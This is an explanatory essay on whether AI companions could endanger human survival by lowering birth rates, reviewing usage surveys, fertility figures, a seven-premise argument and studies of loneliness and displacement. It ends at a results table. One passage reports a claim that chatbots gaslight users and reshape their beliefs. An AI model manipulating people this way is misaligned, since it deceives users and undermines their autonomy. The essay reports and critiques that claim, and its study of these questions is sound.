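# Could the loss of human relationships to AI threaten human survival?

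## AI companions, birth rates and what counts as a threat to survival

An AI companion is an AI system that a person has an ongoing relationship with, like one with a friend, partner or relative. Some writers argue that humanity could die out if AI companions replaced human partners, friends and carers across whole societies. The reason they give most often is that people would have too few children. The question is whether this could happen, and how.

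People are asking this question now because two trends overlap. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, chatbots that can hold long, convincing conversations have become ordinary consumer products. Chamie (2026), in *Chatbots & AI Companions*, an opinion piece for the Inter Press Service, puts the number of monthly chatbot users at about a billion, or 12% of the world's population. Meanwhile, birth rates have kept falling, and the world as a whole is now close to the point where each generation only just replaces itself.

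Birth rates were falling long before AI companions existed. The world average was about five children per woman in 1950, according to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025), and the United Nations estimates that it had fallen to 3.31 by 1990. AI companions therefore cannot explain why birth rates became low, but the worry is that they could push them even lower and keep them there.

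Writers on the subject often conflate three claims about AI companionship. The first is that it harms its users. The second is that it weakens societies, for example by leaving fewer people willing to care for the old or cooperate with strangers. The third and most extreme is that it could cause human extinction. Even strong proof that it harms users would not by itself show that it could cause extinction.

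### What AI companions are

The best-known companion products are apps such as Replika, Character.AI and, in China, XiaoIce. Each has millions of active users, according to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025). Users talk with a character that has a name and a personality, and they can usually shape both. Companions also appear in other products. Elon Musk's company xAI put a flirtatious, sexually explicit character inside its Grok app, and Curio sells stuffed animals that use a language model to talk to children as young as three.

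Companies build general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to answer questions, draft text and write code, but people also use them for companionship. Knox and colleagues therefore define a companion by the part it plays in someone's life, whatever its designer intended. Their definition requires the bond to look mutual and caring to the human, but leaves open whether the AI system benefits from it.

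Much of the disagreement between published figures on AI companionship comes from differences in what pollsters count. A pollster who asks only about companion apps will miss the man who tells ChatGPT about his divorce every evening, while counting every personal use of a chatbot will include people who once asked it for a joke.

### How many people use them

In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, 4% said they ever use a chatbot for companionship, and 10% said they use one for emotional support or advice (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same survey that about half of adults use chatbots at all and about a quarter use them daily, mostly to look things up or get work done.

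People are most likely to use chatbots for companionship at the ages when they tend to find partners and have children, but few do even then. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that 7% of adults under 30 and 6% of those aged 30 to 49 use chatbots this way, compared with 2% of those aged 50 to 64 and 1% of those 65 and older.

A much larger figure has circulated since July 2026. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina, reports that 27% of American adults who use the internet are "AI companion users". The center screened 4,031 adults in May and classed 1,000 of them this way. Its definition was broad, covering anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Two thirds of the group had used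 AI to entertain themselves. Only 20% had turned to it when lonely, which is about 5% of all online adults and close to Pew's 4%.

The center's survey is more useful as evidence of attachment. Of its companion users, 31% (about 8% of online adults) consider their chatbot a friend, 19% have given it a name, and 9% (roughly 2.4% of online adults) have used AI for romantic chat. Some of that last group will have tried it once out of curiosity, so the share with a lasting romantic attachment is probably smaller, though this kind of survey can't measure how much smaller. Most companion use seems to happen on general assistants, since 83% of the companion users had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 8% had used Character.AI.

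It is harder to tell how many adults use AI for companionship every day. The center found that 36% of its companion users talk to a chatbot daily, but that counts use for any purpose, including homework and recipes, as does Pew's figure of a quarter.

The figures are higher among teenagers, and the gap between trying a companion and relying on one is wider. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reports that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion at least once. Common Sense Media, an American group that studies children's use of media, defined companions as tools that take on a persona or character, and Futurism notes that it distinguished them from general-use chatbots like ChatGPT. According to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, 52% used a companion at least a few times a month, including 21% who did so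 a few times a week and 13% daily. About a third of all teenagers had used one for social interaction or relationships. This included conversation practice, role-play and friendship as well as romance, so the figure is only an upper limit on romantic use.

Newer surveys of young people asked different questions and found lower figures. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports Pew's finding that 16% of American teenagers use AI for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. For *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who use AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, and 5% did so daily. Among all the children surveyed, 56% said they would go first to a trusted adult with such a problem, 32% to a friend and 5% to a chatbot. The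 lower figures don't show that use fell after 2025, because the surveys' questions differ too much to establish a trend.

All of these surveys are American. Chamie cites an estimate of 50 to 100 million active users of dedicated AI companions worldwide, about 1% of humanity at most. The estimate is rough and excludes everyone who uses a general assistant as a companion.

We also can't tell from the number of users how AI relationships affect human ones. They may add to relationships with people, or they may replace them, which is called social substitution. A related term, displacement, means that a person spends less time or effort on other people because of time spent with a technology. The argument about birth rates depends most on whether AI relationships affect coupling, the forming of lasting partnerships, married or not.

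### Birth rates and replacement

The standard measure of births is the total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates for each age. Statisticians calculate it by adding up the average number of births per woman at each age in a single year. If women at every age from 20 to 39 averaged 0.1 births this year, and no one younger or older had any, the total fertility rate would be 20 × 0.1, or 2.0. Because the rate combines women of different ages in one year instead of following the same women through their lives, it dips when many women put off having children, even if they go on to have just as many later.

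Replacement level is the total fertility rate at which a population holds steady without migration. *The global fertility crisis is already here*, by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in The Spectator, explains why it is a little above two. For a generation to replace itself, each woman must on average have one daughter who lives long enough to have children of her own. Slightly more boys are born than girls, so in Britain it takes about 2.06 births to produce one daughter. About 98% of British girls survive to their reproductive years, and dividing 2.06 by 0.98 gives the commonly cited replacement level of 2.1.

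The same calculation gives a higher replacement rate for the world as a whole. Some countries have a larger surplus of boys, often because of sex-selective abortion, which raises the average number of births per girl born to 2.08. More girls die young in poor countries, which lowers the share who survive to childbearing age to 0.94. Dividing 2.08 by 0.94 gives 2.21 births per woman.

That small difference explains much of a current dispute. The newest United Nations estimate, from the 2024 revision of its *World Population Prospects*, is 2.25 births per woman. *Human Extinction: A Demographic Perspective* (2025) cites similar estimates of 2.2 from the Population Reference Bureau and 2.29 from the US Census Bureau. According to the IMF, world fertility will fall below 2.1 around 2050, and population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

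Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick disagree. "As of 2026, humanity is likely below replacement fertility," they write in the abstract of a paper reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, gives their figures: replacement near 2.20 for the world, actual fertility at roughly that level, and a population that peaks at about 9 billion around 2056. (Population can grow for decades after fertility drops below replacement, because the large generations already alive are still having children.)

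Their best evidence is that recent births have come in below the UN's projections. In 37 countries the shortfall was about 1.65 million births, or 9.3%. Those countries account for only about 18 million expected births, while the world has roughly 132 million a year. If the shortfall is for a single year, and births everywhere else matched the projections, the UN's global figure of 2.25 births per woman would fall to about 2.22. The global rate would be below replacement only if births also fell short in countries that have not yet reported or that keep poor records. Nobody has counted those births, but a shortfall is plausible because Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find the steepest falls in low- and middle-income countries.

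The two sides' estimates of current global fertility therefore differ by only a few hundredths of a child per woman, and many countries' records are too patchy to show which is right. Their forecasts for the next thirty years differ far more. For human survival, how low fertility goes and whether it stays there matter much more than the exact year it falls below the replacement level. More than half of all countries are already below 2.1, according to IISD, and some are far below it. Aris gives 0.87 for Singapore in 2025 and around 0.8 for South Korea.

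Averages like these also hide communities that have many more children than their neighbours, such as the Amish in the United States. How much such groups can raise the average over several generations depends on what share of their children stay in the community and keep its way of life.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and risk factors

Extinction means the death of every human being, with no descendants. The impact of a large enough asteroid could cause it.

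Existential catastrophe is a wider term than extinction. In a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions cover extinction, but they also cover a worldwide tyranny that no one could ever overthrow, even if billions of people went on living under it. A tyranny that fell after two centuries would not count, however terrible it was, because humanity could still recover.

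Ord also described "risk factors", which make an existential catastrophe more likely but cannot cause one alone. His leading example is war between great powers. Such a war might well leave most of humanity alive, but governments fighting it would be quicker to build new and more dangerous weapons and slower to cooperate against other shared threats. The size of a risk factor is the chance of an existential catastrophe with the factor present minus the chance without it. If AI companions weakened societies without depopulating them, they might count as a risk factor.

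Neither Bostrom nor Ord considers a risk existential just because it affects many people. Bostrom classified risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (whether the victims can recover). One of his examples of a global but endurable risk was the thinning of the ozone layer.

Air pollution harms people on a huge scale without threatening human survival. The World Health Organization estimates that 99% of people breathe air dirtier than its guidelines allow and that around seven million die early each year as a result. Yet the world still has about twice as many births as deaths from all causes, and pollution could continue at today's level for centuries without bringing humanity closer to extinction. By contrast, if each generation had too few children to replace itself and this never changed, the population would eventually reach zero, even if nobody suffered. If AI companions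 made half of humanity lonelier, that would harm some four billion people, but it would be an existential risk only if it also threatened to bring about an outcome from which humanity could not recover.

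## The argument and the steps it needs

Many people warn about what AI companions might do to humanity, but few of them predict extinction. Most predict a smaller or lonelier population, and headlines and blurbs written by others have sometimes made those predictions sound worse.

### What the proponents claim

The most extreme claim comes from Kaoru Aguilera Katayama, whose abstract describes a "cascading extinction model" of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In this model, chatbots affect users through gaslighting, which here means flatly contradicting what users believe, perceive or feel, and through "domestication", which means quietly reshaping their ideas toward whatever the system treats as safe. Aguilera Katayama argues that these damage mental health, drive some users to suicide, and erode romantic relationships so that people have fewer children, and that current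 safety rules add to the domestication. The abstract concludes that without radical intervention, language models are "a plausible pathway to human extinction within centuries".

This is a claim that extinction could happen, and the abstract gives no probability for it. The paper's standing is weak. The website Synapse Social lists it without a journal or a university. The abstract also describes language models as serving "billions of users" as companions, advisers and conversational partners, but only about a billion people use chatbots in a given month. Gaslighting is an odd starting point, because people are unlikely to prefer a chatbot to a spouse if it keeps contradicting them. Most other versions of the argument assume that AI companions will be too pleasant to resist.

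Subhash Kak, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Oklahoma State University, made the most widely reported forecast. According to NDTV's *AI May Reduce World Population To 100 Million By 2300, Expert Warns* (2025), Kak said that the world's population could fall to 100 million by "2300 or 2380". His main reason is that people will not want children who are destined to be unemployed. Romance is only a minor part of the argument. Mind Matters' *If AI Takes Too Many Jobs, Could the Birth Rate Plummet?* quotes a New York Post report that lists romance among the fields where experts fear AI is making people obsolete, but the report attributes the fall in births to unemployment and the cost of raising children.

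A hundred million people would be a little over 1% of today's population. Very low birth rates could produce this unprecedented collapse if they lasted, but it would still leave more people than now live in Germany. The Institute for Family Studies, an American research group, nonetheless used the word "tech-stinction" in its headline about the story. Kak is an engineer and attributed the number to demographers he did not name. He told reporters "I'm not saying that these trends will continue", only that they are hard to reverse. According to a review of his book in India Currents, Kak expects AI to cause a steeper decline than the demographers forecast, and he thinks people already find less fulfilment in raising children than they used to.

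Eugenia Kuyda, who founded Replika, knows the products better than any of the other writers. In a January 2025 TED talk, recounted in Simpol's *The promise, peril of AI companionship*, she called AI companions potentially the most dangerous technology humans have ever made and said that, done badly, they could "destroy human civilization". She reasoned that an AI may soon know and adapt to its user better than any person can, and that people will then have even less reason to deal with each other. But people survive in the future she described, where they "thrive as physical organisms but slowly die inside". TED's blurb for the talk, *Can AI companions help heal loneliness?*, used the phrase "humanity's final downfall", which is stronger than anything in Simpol's account.

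Kuyda's remedy was a better AI companion, designed to push people back toward their friends, so she was also promoting a product when she gave the warning. She stepped down as Replika's chief executive in early 2025 and remains an adviser. In a later interview with Rödder (2026), *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*, she still spoke of "a big risk", but described it as the kind that comes with any technology, and compared companions to a knife that can kill someone or make a salad. She opposed regulation by law and said that only a small number of people use Replika for romance, which, if true, weakens any link between that app and birth rates. Her successor, Klochko, who also has a product to sell, is more optimistic. In *AI isn't the problem, it just forgot real life* (2026), he wrote that Replika deepens human connection and does not replace it.

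The February 2026 Irish Times column *Is this the way the world ends?* is a reprint of a piece by Sarah O'Connor of the Financial Times. She argued that young men and women are already drifting apart, in their politics and in how much time they spend together, and that AI partners who never reject anyone are arriving at just the wrong moment. She wondered who would settle for a flawed human after getting used to an attentive bot. She also cited the view of Zilan Qian, of the Oxford China Policy Lab, that China's plan to regulate humanlike AI partly reflects worry about its birth rate. O'Connor mentions extinction in a closing joke on T. S. Eliot ("Not with a bang, but a whisper from your AI lover"), and she raises the question without making a forecast.

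A 2023 online essay calling for regulation of AI partners makes the weakest claim about the future, predicting fewer couples and children rather than extinction, but it gives the clearest account of how AI companions could lower births. It describes a young man who has trouble finding a girlfriend, perhaps because of acne or a couple of bad first experiences. He tries an AI girlfriend, grows attached, and stops looking for a human one. After a year he feels he is missing out and leaves it, but real dates seem dull and unreliable by comparison. He returns to the AI, which has improved in the meantime, and accepts with some sadness that he won't have children. The author, who claims no expertise in psychology, was about 75% confident that unregulated AI partners would be a huge blow to society, comparable to social media, and wanted companies to stop accepting most new users under 30.

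Of these five sources, only Aguilera Katayama asserts that extinction could follow, and it is the least well supported of the five. That doesn't make the argument wrong, since its best-known advocates may not have made the best case for it. The argument is easier to judge once all its steps are laid out.

### The argument in seven premises

The version that runs through birth rates needs all of the following to be true:

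1. People come to prefer the company of AI to the company of other people.
2. They give up human relationships for it, or never form them, instead of having both.
3. This happens in nearly every country and culture.
4. As a result, births fall far below replacement level.
5. Births stay that low for centuries.
6. No group escapes by continuing to have enough children.
7. Nobody corrects the decline, whether by policy, technology or a change of heart.

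If all seven hold, each generation is smaller than the one before until there is nobody left.

Preferring AI company and giving up people are separate steps, because many people could enjoy an AI's conversation more than their husband's and stay married. People could also give up on human partners while still preferring them. The young man in the 2023 essay would have liked a human partner, at least at first, but he gradually stopped looking because something easier was available. A society full of people like him would have fewer couples even if most of them said they preferred humans. The argument could therefore still hold with a weaker first premise, that AI company is good enough to stop people from looking for a partner.

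Which relationships people give up also matters, because births depend mainly on people forming couples. A married mother of three who confides only in ChatGPT has still had more children than the average needed to keep a population stable.

The fourth premise contains a causal claim. If the population dwindled because of unemployment, as Kak expects, or the cost of housing, the species might be in danger, but the loss of human relationships to AI would not be the cause. AI companions would not have to cause the whole decline, though, since birth rates were already low without them.

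Researchers can start to test the early premises now by following users of AI companions and comparing them with people who don't use them. The premises about centuries of low births, groups that escape the decline and the failure to correct it can't be tested this way, because they are forecasts of how societies will behave long after everyone now alive is dead. Replika, one of the first companion apps, dates from 2017, so not even one generation has grown up with the technology.

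Extinction would require all seven premises, but the second alone could mean harm to many users, and the first four together would mean ageing, shrinking societies with fewer workers to support the old.

AI companions could also lead to extinction by two routes that don't require a low birth rate. The first is early deaths and failed child-rearing. Lonely people tend to die younger (Kuyda cited research in her talk that puts their risk of early death 50% higher), and children raised mostly by machines, or by parents absorbed in them, might grow up unable to raise children of their own. Aguilera Katayama combines this route with the birth-rate one by counting both suicides and lost births. The second route is lost cooperation. People who get all their company from AI might lose the trust and practice they need to work with strangers. Societies could then be less able to deal with a pandemic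 or avoid a war, which would make AI companions a risk factor in Ord's sense.

### Multiplying the steps

A long chain of steps can be improbable even when each step looks plausible. To find the probability that all seven premises are true, we multiply together the probability of each premise given that the earlier ones are true. If each of these probabilities is 50%, the result is 1 in 128, or about 0.8%.

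The answer depends heavily on the number that goes in:

| Probability of each step, given the earlier ones | Probability of all seven |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.006% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 70% | 8% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 48% |

A 0.8% chance of human extinction would still be worth worrying about. But someone who thinks extinction by this route is more likely than not has to be about 91% sure of each step on average, including the steps about what people will do in the 24th century.

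Some people who think about AI risk distrust sums like this, mainly because of an argument in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. His example is a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six things that Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2% overall. By the following March Trump had got through four of them. Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance that he would get through the remaining two, while prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

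Yudkowsky saw three ways to go wrong. People forget to condition each step's probability on the earlier steps, or adjust it too little, because it is hard to imagine how much they would change their minds after four surprises in a row. They overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome. And they avoid extreme probabilities like 95%, so anyone who wants a small answer can get one by adding steps.

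All three problems affect the seven premises, and the last is easy to demonstrate. If someone splits "births stay that low for centuries" into three premises, one per century, and gives each 50%, the total drops from 1 in 128 to 1 in 512, or about 0.2%, although nobody has learned anything new. Someone else might treat preferring AI and giving up people as a single step, and count groups that escape and attempts at correction as part of whether births stay low. That leaves four steps, which at 50% each give a total of about 6%. The difference between 0.2% and 6% comes only from how the argument was divided.

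Conditioning each premise on the earlier ones causes more trouble. If births worldwide stayed far below replacement for many centuries, then almost by definition no group escaped the decline and nobody corrected it, since a community that kept having large families would eventually pull up the world average. Given centuries of low births, the last two premises should therefore get close to 100%, which raises the total to about 3%. But anyone who notices this should also reconsider the 50% given to centuries of low births, and I expect most people would lower it, because it now has to account for every possible escape and correction.

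Links between the steps can make extinction either more or less likely. If AI companions had already won over nearly everyone, earlier attempts to correct the problem would presumably have failed, which is a reason to expect later ones to fail too. But a government facing empty schools and a collapsing pension system has far more reason to act than one facing a mild decline in births, so people may try harder to reverse the decline as it gets worse.

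A full estimate would also have to include the routes through deaths and through lost cooperation. Adding them would not double the total just because there are more routes. All three start with people giving up each other's company for AI, so all three fail if that doesn't happen on a large scale.

The method also has defenders. Jeff Kaufman, who blogs as jefftk, had estimated the odds that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work, and Yudkowsky called his estimate a ridiculous example of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk 2016), Kaufman replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going well. He agreed that it is hard to properly imagine being in a world where several surprising things have already happened, and that this is a reason to take such forecasts less seriously. But he thought that breaking a big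 uncertain question into steps usually works better than guessing at the whole. Businesses do this all the time when they estimate what share of the people who see a product will buy it.

Kaufman is right that the multiplication is sound, but the business example makes the method look more reliable than it is here. A company can check its guess for each step against thousands of past customers. There are no past cases of a species replacing its relationships with software, so no comparable data supports any of the seven numbers, and the 0.8% figure should not be quoted as an estimate of the risk.

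Even if all of these objections hold, the chain can't be more probable than its least probable step. If there is a 1% chance that every group on Earth fails to maintain its population, given everything else in the argument, then the chance of extinction by this route is at most 1%, no matter how the other steps are divided or how strongly they are linked. Good evidence about the least probable step is therefore more useful than careful guesses about all seven.

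### Where people part ways

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the exact points on which optimists and pessimists about AI disagree. They used language models to extract guests' arguments about AI from every episode from April 2018 to March 2026 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show about science and technology. The models split the arguments into conclusions and premises, then sorted the premises into types, such as claims about current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. The researchers then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones on the same topic to see which premises conflicted.

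They looked separately at three debates: existential risk, jobs and human relationships. On existential risk, 82% of the pairs reached incompatible conclusions, compared with only 26% on relationships. For example, one person could agree both with a guest who says that chatbots comfort lonely people and with a guest who says that real friends are better, even though the two guests may sound like opponents.

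When podcast guests contradicted each other about relationships, they seldom disagreed about present facts. Claims about present facts made up about a third of the premises but only 7% of the root disagreements, meaning those that didn't simply follow from another disagreement. Claims about cause and effect made up 24% of the premises but 42% of the root disagreements. The biggest question was whether AI adds to human relationships or replaces them, which is the second of the seven premises. Values and definitions also came up more than their share of the premises would predict, which happened only in this debate. But that excess could be chance, because there were only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions to compare. Podcast guests are also a narrow, tech-minded sample.

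The study compares the views of Kuyda and Andrew Huberman, a neuroscientist and podcaster. Kuyda argued that conversation with AI can measurably reduce loneliness. Huberman objected that human interaction is preferable, so feeling better thanks to an artificial partner may not be the kind of good she took it for. He didn't dispute her measurements, and Koçak and colleagues found that the two disagreed only about values.

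That dispute matters a lot for whether a world of AI relationships would be good, but hardly at all for whether it would die out. If a woman with an AI partner never looks for a man, she will have the same number of children whether she regards the AI as a true companion or a toy. All seven premises are about what people will do, so evidence could in principle settle the early ones, even between people who will never agree on what counts as a real relationship. Values matter again at the last step, because people who think an AI partner is as good as a human one will see less that needs correcting.

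## Do AI companions replace human relationships?

The first two premises of the birth-rate argument are that people come to prefer the company of AI and that they give up human relationships for it.

Some users of companion apps already fit the first premise. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes a survey in which Replika users said they felt closer to their AI companion than to friends or colleagues, but less close to it than to family members. In a similar survey, ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below all of their human relationships.

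Researchers have only recently begun to test the second premise, with experiments and year-long surveys.

### Three explanations for the same pattern

Suppose a survey finds that people who talk to AI companions a lot spend less time with other people. One explanation is displacement, in which the AI takes up time they would have spent with others. If this is right, people should spend less time with others after they start using an AI companion, and more if they stop.

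Another explanation is that people who are already lonely choose AI because they have few others to talk to. If so, loneliness should come before chatbot use, and giving a chatbot to randomly chosen people, or taking it away from them, should make no difference to their social lives.

A third hypothesis is that AI complements human contact and so increases it. A shy person might practise on a chatbot, gain confidence and go out more. Even if selection hides this effect in surveys, an experiment could reveal it, because people given a chatbot would end up with more human contact than people without one.

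All three could be true of different people, or of the same person at different times. A one-time survey can't distinguish between them. For example, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with small social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions have lower well-being. Using the chatbots may have made these people feel worse, or they may have sought support because they already felt bad.

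Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed survey answers from 467 American and British adults who use AI socially. They sorted them into five groups, from those who treated the AI as a useful object to those who had an intimate bond with it. The more intimate the bond, the more the AI met people's need to feel cared for and close to someone. Loneliness differed only slightly between the groups, so it seems that people can feel cared for by an AI and still be lonely.

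### Following users for a year

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, 439 of whom answered again about a year later. It measured how much users involved chatbots in their daily lives, used them for company, and confided in them. On all three measures, users who were more engaged at the second survey spent less time with other people in person.

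The association was small, with standardised coefficients between −0.14 and −0.17. At −0.17, if 100 users were ranked from least to most time spent with other people, a user with average engagement would be in about 50th place. A user more engaged than five sixths of the others would, on average, be in about 43rd.

This looks like displacement, and the researchers interpret it that way, but their data can't show whether heavy use or reduced contact with people came first. They asked about time spent with people only in the second survey, which also supplied the engagement scores, so we don't know whether the heavy users already saw fewer people a year earlier. Someone who lost touch with friends in the spring and turned to Character.AI in the summer would produce the same result as someone who turned to Character.AI first and then lost touch with friends.

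The study also lost 63% of its participants, largely because they had left the website where the researchers recruited them. At the start, those who came back had been lighter users, less happy, and more often single than those who didn't. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for these differences but couldn't adjust for unmeasured ones.

In their study, people who used Character.AI intensively at the start were more likely to be using it for company a year later, including people who hadn't originally come for that. This counts against a simple version of selection, in which lonely people seek out an AI friend and everyone else uses chatbots as tools. Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, found something similar in 1,506 popular posts from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. Members often described a romance that began by accident while they were using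 a chatbot for practical things. A forum like that attracts the most attached users, so it can't show how often this happens.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, could better tell whether loneliness or chatbot use came first, because they surveyed people up to four times over a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia took part, and 979 completed all four surveys. At each survey, between 26% and 30% had recently used a chatbot for social purposes, which included asking for advice about life decisions.

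Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, which is consistent with selection. People who increased their chatbot use also tended to feel more isolated four months later, which is consistent with displacement, but this result came from a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict feeling disconnected.

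The evidence here is stronger for selection, which showed up on both measures. Folk told 404 Media, in *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, that the effects in the two directions were small and about equal, and cautioned against calling the pattern a "spiral" because something else in people's lives could be driving both the loneliness and the chatbot use. The overall figures also showed little sign of a spiral, since average social chatbot use stayed about the same all year.

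### Giving people a chatbot

Experiments can avoid the problem of selection, because the researchers decide who uses the chatbot. In the largest early attempt, a four-week trial published in March 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, by text or by voice. They steered some participants toward personal topics and others away from them. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Those who talked to the chatbot longest were lonelier, saw less of other people and depended on it more.

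The trial can't show that chatbots isolate people, though newspapers and later researchers have often cited it as evidence that they do. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, point out that the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the small changes over the month might have happened anyway. Participants also chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so the link between long conversations and loneliness is open to the same doubts as a survey finding.

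Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 American adults to chat with Replika or, as a control, play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day, and checked their compliance with daily screenshots. Among the 155 people who finished the three-week trial, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (measured by a questionnaire about friendships, family and belonging), or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

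The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. With fewer than 80 people in each group, it would usually miss an effect much smaller than half a standard deviation, and the association Zhang and colleagues found was about a third of that size. But the trial does make it unlikely that ten minutes a day with Replika quickly transforms an ordinary person's social life.

One result might favour the complement hypothesis. After one week and again after two, the Replika group reported a stronger desire to connect with others than the word-game group, scoring about 1.9 on a five-point scale against 1.5. The difference had disappeared by the third week. The questions were about whether people wanted or needed company, support or someone to talk to "right now", so a higher score might mean that the chatbot had made people keener on human company, or that it had made them feel that they lacked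 it.

Most of the Replika users didn't form a habit of using it, either. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of those who answered a follow-up survey had used Replika again, while 62% of the other group had kept playing word games.

### Comparing a chatbot with a stranger

Elizabeth Dunn's laboratory at the University of British Columbia compared texting a chatbot with texting a real person. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how the researchers randomly assigned 296 first-term students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they didn't know, others texted "Sam", a chatbot the researchers had designed to be a caring friend, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal.

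According to 404 Media, loneliness fell by about 9% among the students who texted each other and by about 2% in both the Sam and journal groups. Sam improved students' mood more than the journal did, but it didn't reduce their loneliness any more.

Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did, so a lack of warmth doesn't explain the result. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that students who talked to Sam lacked the chance to give something back. Students were more likely to respond in kind to a person than to the chatbot, and Li thinks supporting someone else makes people feel they matter.

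De Freitas offers more ordinary explanations. The paired students had briefly met in person beforehand, and it isn't clear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student could introduce you to other friends, which Sam couldn't. First-year students are also surrounded by potential friends, and Dunn herself suggested that AI companions might do more for isolated people, such as the elderly.

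*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), an earlier paper by De Freitas and three colleagues, had a more favourable result. People felt less lonely after talking to a chatbot, and the relief was about as great as from talking to a human stranger and greater than from watching YouTube or keeping a journal. However, the relief didn't build up from one conversation to the next over a week of daily use.

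The two sets of results are compatible if chatbots relieve loneliness only briefly. De Freitas and his colleagues measured loneliness straight after a conversation, while Li and Dunn measured it after two weeks. Folk, who also worked on the student trial, calls chatbots "social junk food" because they are pleasant at the time but less nourishing than human company.

If chatbots don't relieve loneliness for long, users still have a reason to look for human company, which weakens the extinction argument. But short-lived relief could also support the argument, because someone who feels better for an hour every evening might put off looking for years.

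### Taking AI away

The strongest evidence for displacement comes from people who hardly used AI for company. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to stop using AI assistants. They randomly assigned about half to stop for fourteen days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked the websites of more than thirty assistants and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for cheating.

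Compared with the one-day group, people who went two weeks without AI became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely and had 0.18 standard deviations more in-person contact. On the scale of 100 people used above, a person in the middle would move about four places for loneliness and seven for in-person contact. The gap between the groups in daily time spent socialising widened over the two weeks. Time spent working didn't change.

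Most of these people had used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues. About 8% of those who described their fortnight said they turned to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, and 19% said they sought more contact in general. Others said they spent less time on their devices or felt more present in conversations.

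People lose small exchanges this way because asking ChatGPT is easier, whether or not they prefer a machine's company. This kind of displacement could therefore affect far more people than AI romance does, but it is also much milder. Someone who no longer phones her mother for a recipe probably still phones her about other things.

The size of the effect is uncertain. People paid $80 to spend two weeks without AI knew what they had given up, and may have made a special effort to see friends or noticed it more when they did. The researchers had the control group give up AI for one day, partly to reduce this problem, but a day is much easier than two weeks. More people also dropped out of the control group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), although a reweighted analysis gave similar results.

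Displacement alone also doesn't easily explain the follow-up results. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the people who had given up AI for longer were still less lonely than the others, by 0.16 standard deviations. They said they were using AI less than the control group, but records from those who shared their ChatGPT data showed no significant difference. They may have kept up the contacts they made during the experiment, or the experience may have changed how they answered questions about loneliness.

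### Why the results differ

| Study | People | Length | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 439 Character.AI users | 1 year | More and less engaged users | More engaged users spent less time with people |
| Folk and Dunn | 2,149 adults | 1 year | The same people over time | Loneliness predicted chatbot use; the reverse held on one measure of two |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 155 adults | 3 weeks | Replika or word games | No significant difference in loneliness or social health |
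| UBC | 296 students | 2 weeks | Student, chatbot or journal | Only texting a student reduced loneliness |
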